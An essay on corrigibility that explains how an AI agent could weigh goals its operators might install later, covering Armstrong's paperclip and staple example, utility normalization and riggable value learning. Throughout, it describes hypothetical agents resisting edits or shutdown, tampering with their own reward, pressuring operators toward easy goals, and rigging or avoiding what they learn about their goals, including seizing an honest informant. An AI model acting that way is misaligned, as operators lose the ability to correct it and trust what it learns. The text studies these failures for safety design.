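# Specifying the Goals an AI's Operators Might Install Later

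## Why should an agent care about goals it has not yet been given?

In decision theory and AI research, an artificial agent is a system that chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve some goal. Its operators, the people entitled to change it or switch it off, may discover that they gave it the wrong goal, or may want something different from it next year. They then make an edit, replacing the old goal with another. Most safety research on edits is about whether the agent will resist them. But even an agent that doesn't resist can cause problems long before an edit, because in working hard for its present goal it can use up or destroy what the next goal will need.

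To avoid such damage, an agent would have to give some weight now to goals it does not yet have. Deciding which goals to include and how much weight to give them is first a problem in decision theory and then one in engineering.

### Utility, expectation and belief

A goal enters the mathematics as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. Where an action could end in several ways, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

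EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and illustrates it with a cook deciding whether to crack one more egg into an omelet. Suppose a large omelet has utility 10, a small one 6 and a ruined one 0, and one egg in ten is rotten. Cracking the egg has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and stopping has 6, so the cook cracks it.

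Doubling all three utilities, or adding 50 to each, would change none of the cook's choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. Utility has no natural unit or zero. This doesn't matter while an agent has one goal, but it causes problems when the agent has to add the utilities of two.

The one-in-ten figure is the cook's prior, the probability the cook gives to "rotten" before looking at any evidence. Now the egg smells odd. Suppose 80% of rotten eggs smell odd and only 5% of fresh ones do. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the probability of the smell under that hypothesis. This gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for rotten and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for fresh, so the new probability of "rotten" is 0.08 / 0.125, or 64%. Cracking the egg is now worth 3.6, and the cook stops. The same arithmetic applies when the hypotheses are goals that the operators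 might have in mind. Because the rule multiplies by the prior, a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

### What "corrigible" means

Suppose an agent maximises a utility function U, and its operators want to replace U with another function, U*. After the edit, the agent's actions will serve U*, which in most cases will lead to futures that score lower on U. Since the agent judges futures by U, it has a reason to prevent the edit. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that this remains true even if the agent knows perfectly well that its programmers meant to give it U* all along, because it still judges the edit by U.

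Their word for an agent that cooperates with correction in spite of this incentive was "corrigible", and they set four minimum requirements:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts by its programmers to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the fault.
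4. It preserves the programmers' power to correct it and shut it down as it rewrites itself or builds new systems, so any agent it creates must be corrigible as well.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an exception to an agent's incentive to keep its current goal. The agent may gain, by its old goal, from adopting a new one if other agents can see its goal and will treat it better after the change. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects more broadly that an agent may have many final goals at once, including respect for human preferences, and that nothing follows about the whole set from the fact that survival serves one of them. The argument for resistance therefore needs further assumptions about what the goals are and how much each one weighs. That seems right, and it means the argument depends on what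 a designer would have to specify.

Soares and colleagues studied a small version of this problem by looking for a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. The function should make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, give it no reason to prevent a press, give it no reason to cause one, make it build other agents only if they also obey the button, and otherwise leave it pursuing its normal goal. None of their candidates met all five conditions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a construction that meets four of them but needs an extension to meet the condition on new agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five across a class of environments in which the agent can, among other things, switch itself off for zero reward or tamper with its own reward and lock in a higher one.

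### Paperclips and staples

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, returned to the fourth requirement in *Corrigibility thoughts I* (2017), a short post on the forum LessWrong. He concludes that, unless extra options can lower expected utility, "the AI must care about every possible utility at least a bit". Here, caring about a goal just means giving it positive weight when comparing actions.

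The agent in the example maximises paperclips and has some income to invest. Its operators are virtually certain to turn it into a staple maximiser later. The best way to promote either product is to take over the company that makes it, General Paperclips or Staples United.

An agent that does its own investing has two options. Under option A, it buys shares in General Paperclips and gives up the right to trade again. Under option B, it buys the same shares but keeps the right to sell them later and buy Staples United. If the agent instead delegates the investing, option A is a sub-agent that will only ever pursue paperclips, and option B is a corrigible sub-agent, which the operators can convert to staples. Under the fourth requirement, an agent that delegates obviously must choose B. But the money ends up in the same places whether or not the agent delegates. Armstrong concludes that the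 requirement has to be about keeping the agent's future decisions flexible, whoever carries them out, and not only about sub-agents.

Option C gives the agent slightly more of General Paperclips but destroys Staples United and most of the rest of the world. If the operators survive, they can still press their button, and the agent will still accept the edit, but the new staple maximiser will have nothing to make staples from.

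Armstrong argues that giving the agent a general liking for flexibility, with no mention of staples, would not be enough. Such an agent would seem to have grounds for refusing option C, which closes off the future, but option D is just as destructive and still leaves the agent choices afterwards. The two middle columns below give Armstrong's figures, where "or" marks a choice the agent has kept open. The last two give the expected values if the chance of the edit is 99.9999%.

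| Option | Paperclip utility | Staple utility | Expected paperclip utility | Expected utility by the goal finally in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| B | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| C | 101 | −1,000,000 | 101 | about −999,999 |
| D | 101 or 0 | −1,000,000 or −999,000 | 0.0001 | about −998,999 |

D offers the widest range of outcomes. The choice it leaves open changes paperclip utility by 101 and staple utility by 1,000, compared with 100 each for B. An agent that simply prefers a wider range of outcomes therefore takes D, even though both of the outcomes it can then choose between are catastrophic.

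Economists have a more careful notion of flexibility, but it does not make the idea work. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later, and who rate a menu at least as highly as any smaller menu it contains. That rule does not rank B against D, because neither menu contains the other. Kreps also showed that one can describe such a chooser as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. So a coherent preference for flexibility already amounts to having a set of possible future tastes, and whether the chooser avoids D depends on whether that set includes a taste for staples.

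### Whose expected utility?

Armstrong's conclusion begins with "unless", which introduces an exception. If an agent chooses by a goal and an observer judges the result by the same goal, a new option can never lower the expected utility of the choice, since the agent can always ignore it. In the example, the agent and the observer use different goals. If an agent with a built-in rule in favour of keeping its investments open is offered only A and B, it takes B, which is worth 100 by the goal finally in force. If it is also offered C, which lies outside the rule and yields one more unit of paperclips, it may take C and lose about a million by that final goal.

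So the premise that options should never hurt is a demand on the designer, not a requirement of rationality. A designer could reject it and instead make sure that nothing like C ever appears among the options. This might work for a thermostat, but it is unlikely to work for a capable agent. Soares and colleagues observe that such systems gain access to strategic options their programmers never considered, and a single option like C would be enough to defeat the approach.

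The last two columns of the table rank the options in nearly opposite orders, and a designer has to choose between them or find something better. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines the possibilities for agents that can rewrite their own goals. It leaves out edits by other people, but its three ways of scoring the future also apply to the example.

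Everitt and colleagues call an agent realistic if it foresees the change in its own behaviour and scores everything by its current goal. Such an agent will not damage its goal by accident, but they note that it will also resist correction by its designers. Given the four options, it uses the fourth column and chooses C. It is nearly certain that it will be edited into a staple maximiser next year, but it gives staples no weight today. If anything, its near-certainty about the edit makes B look worse, because its paperclips disappear under B.

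An ignorant agent also scores options by its current goal, but assumes it will pursue that goal forever. It gives A and B a score of 100 and C and D a score of 101, so it chooses C or D, both of which are disasters.

Only the hedonistic agent, which scores each future moment by whatever goal it will have at that moment, picks B. But this scoring also gives it a reason to change its own goal. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface through which it can reset its utility to a constant 1. If the agent is hedonistic, using the bug is its best action, and they prove that switching to a goal that every outcome satisfies perfectly is always optimal for such an agent. An agent that cared only about satisfying its next goal would have a similar reason to pressure its operators into installing an easy one.

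The same difficulty arises with people's preferences, which also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines whether an AI system should serve a person's past, present or future preferences, and finds that common training practices can reward a system for shifting the preferences it will later be scored on.

The agent therefore needs a score that already includes staples and gives it no reward for influencing the choice between staples and something else. Neither the current goal alone nor the future goal alone provides such a score.

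### Are sub-agents and actions really the same?

The step from sub-agents to actions in general is the most disputable part of the argument. Armstrong claims only that the swap works "in most toy models", and warns that the boundaries of the model are unclear. The swap works whenever the agent's utility depends only on the final outcome and not on how it came about. A designer could try to break the equivalence by adding a rule specifically about building other agents, which forbids building any that the operators cannot correct.

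A sub-agent is hard to define. In an earlier post, *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong asked whether one could be a corporation, a thousand scraps of code that occasionally communicate, an employee, or a pile of rocks with water running through it that happens to work as a slow computer. If a definition leaves something out, the agent has a reason to build that thing. In a comment on *Corrigibility thoughts II* (Armstrong, 2017), The_Jaded_One disagreed, arguing that the abstract notion of creating a sub-agent looks quite robust once a system can represent and reason about it. Armstrong replied that a physical event seems much easier to define than an operator or a sub-agent.

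That exchange settled nothing, and a system with a good grasp of human concepts might well handle the ordinary cases. But a weaker claim than the full equivalence is enough for the conclusion. Option C is a purchase and involves no sub-agent. Even with a perfect definition and a perfect rule from the designer, the agent would have no reason under that rule to leave Staples United intact. Utility indifference has the same gap. This method compensates an agent so that it has nothing to gain or lose from an edit, but as Armstrong notes, the agent does not care about the other possible goals before the edit.

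### How much is "a bit"?

Suppose the agent puts a fixed weight w on staple utility and 1 − w on paperclip utility. Compared with A, option C gains 1 unit of paperclip utility and loses 1,000,000 units of staple utility, so the agent refuses C when 1,000,000w is larger than 1 − w. A weight of about one in a million on staples is enough.

This is less reassuring with different numbers. If C yielded 1,000 extra units of paperclip utility instead of 1, the weight would have to be about one in a thousand, and a large enough gain would outweigh any fixed weight. The agent needs a positive weight to refuse options like C, but whether a particular weight suffices depends on the options available. A tiny weight also doesn't make the agent choose B. With the edit almost certain, B leads to staples and A leads to paperclips, so an agent that applies its fixed weights to the result prefers A until w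 passes one half. It no longer wrecks the world for one more paperclip, but it still locks in its investments. Armstrong's claim still holds, since it is only that the agent will not choose B *without* some care for staples, but something more is needed to move the agent from A to B.

One reader commented under the post that caring about staples a bit can also be read as a small probability of caring about them a lot. Another replied that even a small probability of caring a bit can be enough. Suppose the agent treats the edit as evidence about which goal was right, and scores each case by the goal that turns out to be right in it. B is then worth 100 whatever the probability that staples are the right goal, because the agent will hold the correct shares in either case. B therefore beats A at any probability above zero, and beats C at any probability above roughly one in a million. It can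 be hard to tell from outside whether an agent cares about staples a bit or sees a small probability of caring a lot. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) observes that the standard models descended from Kreps cannot separate a chooser's tastes from the chooser's beliefs about which taste will apply.

On either reading, the sum had to include staples from the start, and it did because Armstrong's example has exactly two products. Real operators might install almost any goal. For each one, there could be some option C that ruins it and spares the rest, so the argument extends from staples to "every possible utility". Taken literally, that phrase also covers the goal of having as few staples as possible. Equal weights on that goal and its opposite cancel out, leaving the agent with no reason to protect the staple factory or to spare it. Before "at least a bit" can guide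 any choice, someone has to specify which goals are in the set and how much each one weighs on a common scale.

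## What must a description of possible future goals contain?

To make a paperclip agent spare the staple company, its designer has to specify four things. The first is the hypothesis space, the set of all goals that the agent's model can express. A model that describes goals as counts of factory products can express goals about staples and thumbtacks, but not the wish that nobody lose a job. The second is the prior over those goals. The third is a common scale for comparing a gain under one goal with a loss under another. The fourth is an edit model, which gives the agent's probabilities for when an edit will come, which goal the edit will install, and how the agent's own actions affect both.

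These are easy to confuse because simple examples use one number for several of them. The 99.9999% chance of an edit in Armstrong's example belongs to the edit model. The weight that stopped the agent from wrecking the world for one more paperclip combined prior and scale. Operators also make mistakes, so the probability that they will install a staple goal may differ from the probability that they want staples. The formulas below ignore this difference and use p(g) for both.

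### One policy for all goals, or one for each

Suppose an agent in state s will never learn anything more about its goal. It has to choose one policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and follow it whatever the right goal may be. Write V_g(s, π) for the expected utility, by goal g, of following policy π from s. The best the agent can do is

F(s) = max over π of Σ p(g) V_g(s, π)

The sum is the expected utility of a single goal, the weighted sum of all the goals in the set. Replacing the set with that goal would not change the agent's behaviour, so the agent has a frozen mixture of goals. In *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky describes an agent whose utility function depends on how a quantum coin fell inside a sealed box that explosives then destroyed. If the agent sees no way of ever finding out how the coin fell, it acts as though it had one fixed utility function. By contrast,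 an agent that values cake at €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy, and at €10 if he didn't, has a reason to study political history.

Now suppose an edit will reveal the goal before the agent has to act. It can then follow a different policy for each goal, and the state is worth

R(s) = Σ p(g) [max over π of V_g(s, π)]

R and F differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. R is never smaller than F, because no single policy can score higher on a goal than the best policy for that goal. The difference, R − F, is the value of learning the goal. If paperclips and staples are equally likely, the tradable shares in Armstrong's option B have F = 50, because the agent must bet on one company, and R = 100. The locked shares in option A have F = R = 50.

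This also changes what happens to a goal and its exact opposite. Suppose a staple factory can make up to 1,000 staples, and the operators are equally likely to want as many as possible or as few as possible.

| What the agent does with the factory now | Staples possible later | Value under the frozen mixture | Value if an edit reveals the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it idle but intact | 0 to 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
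| Wrecks it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Locks it into full production | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Under the frozen mixture, the two goals cancel and the agent is indifferent to everything. If an edit is coming, the intact factory is worth ½ × 1,000 + ½ × 0 = 500, because an agent that wants staples can run it and an agent that wants to avoid them can leave it idle. In general, R for such a pair of goals is half the difference between the highest and lowest attainable utility.

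That is a crude thing to maximise. An agent with only these two goals, equally weighted, would choose Armstrong's option D, which gives up a million units of staple utility but leaves a wide range open. This preference is fragile, because the agent switches to B once the pro-staple goal's probability exceeds about 50.02%.

### Probability and scale trade off exactly

Multiplying all of one goal's utilities by k multiplies that goal's term in either formula by k, and so does multiplying its probability by k. The probabilities may then no longer add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total does not change any choice.

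Suppose the paperclip goal has a probability of 90% and the staple goal 10%, and the agent can make either 100 paperclips or 500 staples. At one point per item, the paperclips are worth 90 expected points and the staples 50. If paperclips instead earn one point per box of 100, they are worth only 0.9 expected points, while the staples are still worth 50. Changing the unit has the same effect on the agent's choice as dividing the odds of the paperclip goal by 100, which would lower its probability from 90% to about 8%. Evidence doesn't undo this, because updating by Bayes' rule leaves the factor of 100 unchanged.

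A prior of 90% on a goal therefore means little until someone has set the scale for each goal's utilities. The goals don't determine these scales, because utility has no natural unit. Philosophers face the same problem in the debate on moral uncertainty, which is about what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is right. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* compares averaging across two theories to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

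That paper is mainly about a worse case, in which a theory only ranks options and assigns them no numbers. Such a theory might rank donating $5,000 to a malaria charity above donating $4,999, and both above bombing a school, without implying that the second gap is larger than the first. One can represent the theory by the set of all utility functions that fit its ranking, but the decision rules that still work with such sets are very permissive. They forbid an option only if another option matches or beats it under every function. If an agent's set of possible goals includes a goal of this kind, that goal gives the agent almost no guidance, so a designer has good reason to require numbers.

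### Rules for a common scale

One simple rule rescales each goal's utilities so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every goal. Another gives every goal the same variance, the average squared distance of its utilities from their mean. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively favour variance, arguing that equally probable theories should have equal influence.

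The two rules can disagree when one goal sorts options into two groups and another gives a few options extreme scores. Suppose an agent may at some point face any of 100 plans. A privacy goal gives 1 to the 50 plans that keep customer data secret and 0 to the rest. A production goal gives 1,000 to one brilliant plan, −1,000 to one disastrous plan, 20 to 49 others and −20 to the remaining 49. Today the agent can choose only between a plan that keeps the data secret but scores −20 on production and one that leaks the data but scores 20. The privacy goal has a probability of 5%.

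| Rule | Rescaled gap by the privacy goal | Rescaled gap by the production goal | Gaps times probabilities | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 against 0.019 | keep the data secret |
| Equal variance | 2 | 0.28 | 0.10 against 0.27 | leak the data |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a similar but more dramatic example. A murderer is at Sophie's door, and she can save her family by lying. She assigns a probability of 1% to a theory that forbids all lies and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If the two theories' ranges are made equal, one lie is as bad under the first theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is under the second. Sophie would then have to tell the truth even if she gave the first theory a probability of only one in 100 million.

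Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formal argument for variance is geometric. With n options, a goal's utilities are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A goal that gives every option the same utility has no influence on any choice, so one can measure a goal's influence by its distance from the nearest goal of that kind. If distance means straight-line distance, equal influence means equal variance. But if distance means the largest difference on any single option, the same argument leads to equal range. They concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice.

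*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post on joint work with the same three philosophers, reports that the range rule has the best formal properties of the rules it examines. Suppose the disastrous plan comes in 50 versions that differ only in the colour of the ink. The variance of the production goal rises sharply, so rescaling the goal by its variance shrinks the differences between ordinary options, but its range does not change. Weighting the options so that the 50 copies share the weight of one would prevent this. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out, there are infinitely many possible options and no obvious, non-arbitrary way to weight them. The range rule, for its part, has trouble with goals that have no upper limit, such as "as many staples as possible".

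A commenter on the post suggested weighting the goals so that a dollar has the same value under each one, then found a flaw in the idea. When a goal has diminishing returns, each dollar adds more value as the agent spends less on it. Equalizing the value of a dollar then means reducing that goal's weight, so the agent spends even less on it and, in the limit, nothing.

Whichever rule designers choose, they should apply it once to everything the agent might face, not separately to each decision. Gustafsson (2022) shows in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that applying a rule separately can lead to a plan that is worse by every theory. Suppose two theories, T₁ and T₂, start out equally likely, and news will soon raise the probability of one of them to, say, 60%. If the news favours T₁, the agent will choose between a risky option, worth 5 by T₁ and 1 by T₂, and a safe option, worth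 4 by both. If the news favours T₂, the risky option will instead be worth 1 by T₁ and 5 by T₂. Rescaling within each decision makes the gap between the options equally large by both theories, so the agent follows the more probable theory and takes the risk every time. That plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 by either theory, whereas always choosing the safe option would be worth 4.

Gustafsson also objects to a scale fixed over a wider set of options, because it lets options that the agent can no longer reach affect what it should do now. This may be a fair complaint about a theory of conscientious choice. But for a designer writing a scale into a machine, it seems a minor drawback, since the fixed scale avoids plans that are worse by every goal in the set.

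### What choices between menus reveal

Economists reached the formula for R from the other end, by asking what a person's choices reveal about the tastes that person expects to have. The theorem of Kreps needs a second condition besides the rule that a menu is never worse than a smaller menu it contains. Payró (2019), in *Revealed Preference and the Subjective State Space Hypothesis*, restates it for a finite number of dishes: if adding the dishes of menu B to menu A brings no benefit, adding them must still bring none after A has gained the dishes of any third menu. A person whose preferences meet both conditions ranks menus as if by

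V(A) = Σ [max over a in A of U_s(a)]

where the sum runs over a set of possible tastes s. This is R with each probability absorbed into the utility next to it. The menu corresponds to the agent's state, the dishes to the policies still open, and the tastes to the goals.

Under Kreps's theorem, different sets of tastes can explain the same preferences over menus. Suppose a person can have salad, steak or fish, always prefers a longer menu, and is indifferent between menus of the same length. Three tastes would explain these preferences, one for each dish, with a utility of 1 for that dish and 0 for the others. Menus of one, two and three dishes are then worth 1, 2 and 3. Six tastes would also explain them, one for each way of ranking the dishes, with a utility of 2 for the first dish, 1 for the second and 0 for the third. The menus are then worth 6, 10 and 12, which puts them in the same order.

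Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) narrowed this down by allowing menus of lotteries, such as a coin flip between two dishes. Suppose a menu contains a flip between salad and fish and another between steak and fish, and the chef offers to add one between salad and steak. If each possible taste is for one dish only, the addition is worthless, because the menu already offers an even chance of every dish. But someone who might turn out to rank salad first, steak second and fish last would value it. Choices between menus of lotteries can therefore tell the three tastes from the six. Under the conditions that Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini set, the set of tastes is "essentially unique", as Payró puts it. When that set is finite, their formula is

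V(A) = Σ μ(s) [max over x in A of U_s(x)]

where x is now a lottery and μ(s) is the probability of taste s.

The formula doesn't determine how likely each taste is or how much is at stake in it. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) prove that the ranking of menus stays the same if we multiply any taste's utilities by a positive number, divide its probability by the same number, and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. They resolve the ambiguity by also observing how often the person later orders each dish. Those frequencies determine the probabilities, which together with the menu choices determine the scale of each taste's utilities, up to one common unit.

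A designer can use only half of this solution. How often operators install each kind of goal is a matter of fact, so the designer can check the edit model against a record of past edits. But the designer can't infer the scales from a new agent's menu choices, because those choices are what the designer is trying to determine. The designer still has to set the scales by deciding how much each goal should count.

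The method can also reveal tastes that a person failed to foresee. If someone saw no value in having a dish on the menu but sometimes orders it, they overlooked a taste. Ahn and Sarver show that the later orders reveal the probability of such a taste but not its scale, because none of the person's earlier menu choices took it into account.

A limited record of choices leaves even the number of tastes uncertain. Payró proves that if any set of tastes explains T choices between pairs of menus, then some set of at most T tastes explains them too. A finite record therefore cannot show whether a person, or a group of operators, has finitely or infinitely many possible goals.

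### Why an endless list has no uniform prior

A designer with a long list of goals and no reason to favour any of them may want to make them all equally probable. With five goals, each gets 20%. But these probabilities depend on how the designer counts goals. If one of the five is to make staples, splitting it into steel staples and copper staples raises the total probability of staples from 20% to a third.

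No uniform prior exists over an infinite list of goals numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If every goal had the same probability ε above zero, any finite group of more than 1/ε goals would have a total probability above 1. If every goal had probability zero, the total would be zero, because standard probability theory requires the probability of such a list to equal the sum of its members' probabilities. One can drop that requirement and give the whole list a probability of 1 while each goal has zero. But Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so no evidence would ever lead the agent to believe in a particular goal.

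Every usable prior on an endless list of goals must favour some of them, because the probabilities must add up to 1. At most 100 goals can have a probability of 1% or more, and the probabilities must shrink towards zero further down the list. The designer might halve the probability at each step, or use a universal prior, which favours goals that a short computer program can describe. Either way, by choosing the order of the list or the programming language, the designer is judging which future goals deserve protection.

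R can be infinite even if each goal is less probable than the one before. If goal number n has a probability of 1/2ⁿ and the agent can achieve a utility of 2ⁿ under it, each goal adds 1 to R, so the sum grows without limit. The agent then can't compare two states that both have infinite value. Keeping every goal's utilities between 0 and 1 prevents this, which is a practical reason for the range rule despite Sophie's predicament.

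### Why the date of the edit matters

The formula for R assumes that the goal becomes known before the agent has to act, but an edit may never come. Suppose an edit comes in time with probability q, and the agent learns nothing about the goal if it doesn't. A state in which the agent can wait without losing anything is then worth qR + (1 − q)F. For the intact staple factory, where F is zero, that is 500q. An agent that considers edits very unlikely therefore has almost no reason to leave the factory standing, even if its list of goals is perfect.

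Waiting also usually reduces the value an agent can produce. Suppose an agent has a coil of wire that can become either paperclips or staples. The wire is worth 1 if used today for the right product and nothing if used for the wrong one. Rust destroys a tenth of the remaining wire every year. If there is a 30% chance that staples are the right goal, making paperclips now has an expected value of 0.7. Keeping the wire until an edit reveals the goal after T years is worth 0.9ᵀ, which is 0.73 after three years and 0.66 after four. The agent should therefore save the wire if the edit will come within three years, and make paperclips now if it will take four or more.

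To decide such cases, the agent needs a probability for each possible date of the edit, not just an average date. For example, if the two goals are equally likely, making paperclips now is worth 0.5. If the edit is also equally likely to come after one year or after twenty, the average wait is ten and a half years, and only a third of the wire would be left by then. That average suggests using the wire at once. But keeping the wire until the edit comes is worth about 0.51, and waiting one year and then using the wire if no edit has come is worth 0.675.

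Operators can also edit an agent more than once. If the staple goal will itself last only a year, a staple maximiser that uses up everything it finds does to the next goal what the paperclip maximiser did to staples. The value of a state then has to include what remains for later goals:

W(s, g) = max over actions of [u_g(s, action) + Σ p(g′ | g) W(s′, g′)]

Here g is the present goal, g′ is the next goal, and s′ is the state after the action. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's model in a similar way. It gives formulas for tastes whose probabilities are the same in every period and for tastes whose probabilities depend on the present taste. In Sadowski's model, the probabilities depend on observable events. Both kinds of dependence seem realistic for operators. A company that has just retooled for staples probably won't go back to paperclips next month, though it might if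 staple prices collapsed.

The formula for W scores each period by the goal in force at the time, as the hedonistic agent does, so it is safe only if the agent's actions cannot change p(g′ | g). The edit model must therefore specify how the agent's actions affect the goal it will be given.

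## How do value-learning agents represent goals they might be given later?

A value learner is an agent that begins without knowing which goal is right and has to find out while it works. Daniel Dewey proposed an early design in 2011. The agent has a pool of utility functions and picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(h | past, a) × [Σ P(u | h) u(h)]

Here h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes. The first probability is the chance of that history if the agent takes action a. The second is the chance that a goal u in the pool is the right one, given that history. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent judges each possible future by the goals that would hold in it.

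This is close to the formula for R, except that the probabilities of the goals now depend on what happens. As with R, an agent with staples in its pool of possible goals has a reason to spare the staple factory.

Dewey leaves both the pool and P(u | h) to the designer. The agent can't learn P(u | h) from experience, because P(u | h) is what turns experience into evidence about goals. If an operator frowns at a box of paperclips, the frown counts in favour of staples only if the designer's rule already connects the two. *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020) compares this to David Hume's problem of getting from "is" to "ought", because facts about the world don't establish preferences until someone specifies how to infer preferences from those facts.

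### An agent that would rather not ask

When an agent learns its goals while acting, the goals it already has can give it a reason to prefer learning one thing over another. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that thinks it equally likely that its goal should be to bake cakes or to cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death earns one point if it matches the correct goal. Before acting, the agent can ask which goal is correct and will get a definitive answer.

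Under Dewey's formula, the agent asks before acting because asking is worth more. Asking is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, because the agent will then do whichever thing turns out to be right. Acting without asking is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, since the agent would cause three deaths and there is an even chance that this is right.

A small mistake in the formula reverses the choice. Suppose the designer lets the agent score every future with today's even weights. Then the cake is worth only half a point even in the future where the agent has heard that cake is right, and the deaths are worth only half their points in the future where it has heard that death is right. Asking is worth 1, less than the 1.5 for not asking. Armstrong warns that this mistake is easy to make without realising it.

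The correct formula also fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth 1, but not asking is still worth 1.5, because the designer's rule changes the weights only when the agent hears the answer. The agent therefore doesn't ask, and causes three deaths. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, it would be very keen to ask and would sacrifice some utility to hear the answer.

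Something has gone wrong here that can't go wrong with ordinary facts. A forecaster who is certain that tomorrow's data will raise the chance of rain to 70% should already put it at 70%. Armstrong imposes the same discipline on goals and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". For every goal u and every action a,

E[P(u) after a] = P(u) now

An answer can change the agent's probability for "cake" from one half to 0 or 1, but the agent must consider both changes equally likely. If it knows the answer will be "cake", it must already care only about cake, so it gains nothing by avoiding the answer.

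This condition turns out to be too weak, because some statements mix values with facts. Suppose the agent can make three of one product and one of the other, and will learn which is which before it acts. It plans to make whichever is easy, which is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5. Now it expects a reliable source to say that the right goal is the hard one. Hearing this would lower its expected utility to 1, so it avoids the source, even though the average probability of "cake" stays at one half whatever it does. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact f:

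E[P(u | f) after a] = P(u | f) now

Under this stronger condition, if asking would reveal that the hard goal is right, the agent must act on that even before it asks. If the agent also scores each future by the goals that hold in that future, it has no motive to steer what it learns about its goal. It still looks for information about its goal when that would improve its decisions, and it doesn't avoid such information when it can get it without giving anything up.

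Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent and suspected that the condition might be too strong to be useful. Designers would then have to restrict the facts it covers, which could be dangerous. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) describes two robots that an agent might build to get around the weaker condition. One rewires people at random to give one answer or the other. The other observes which answer people are about to give and rewires them to give the opposite. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, neither robot changes the expected probability of any goal. The stronger condition rules out both robots, but only if the facts it covers include what people would have said if left alone.

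### Banker or doctor?

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these ideas into two definitions. A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the average of the goals it expects to end up with, each weighted by its probability. It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on the environment μ, so that the agent's observations merely help it work out which environment it is in:

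P(u | h) = Σ P(u | μ) P(μ | h)

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, since the child will score 10 if its goal is to be a banker and 1 if it is to be a doctor. The child's beliefs about what the parents will say determine what kind of learning this is.

| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
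|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the middle row, the child can't change the odds of each goal by choosing whom to ask. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's goal depends on which parent it asks, so no fact about that world determines the goal.

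In the last row, the child picks its own goal. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the score by one point under either goal. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet judged by the banker goal alone, asking her gives 9 instead of 10, and judged by the doctor goal alone, it gives 0 instead of 1. The child accepts a sure loss under both goals to end up with the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this, and that any riggable process will lead to it under some relabelling of the goals.

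The researchers also trained simple agents in a grid of twelve squares, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Every step cost 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as the correct one. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. It stayed undecided and went for the money, which was worth 4.9 by its own estimate but −0.1 under the correct goal. When the mother would have said "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent went to the mother for an answer it could already predict, and scored 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have scored by going straight to the money.

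Learning procedures that sound sensible can have the same defect. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that meets two guards, one honest and one a liar. The AI plans to find out which guard is honest and then accept that guard's answer about whether people want cake or death. Suppose it is almost sure which guard is honest, expects that guard to say "cake", and finds death easier to provide. It can stop investigating just short of certainty, or take control of the honest guard and force a different answer. Asking a random guard and accepting the reply is a proper learning process, even though it may well teach the AI the wrong goal.

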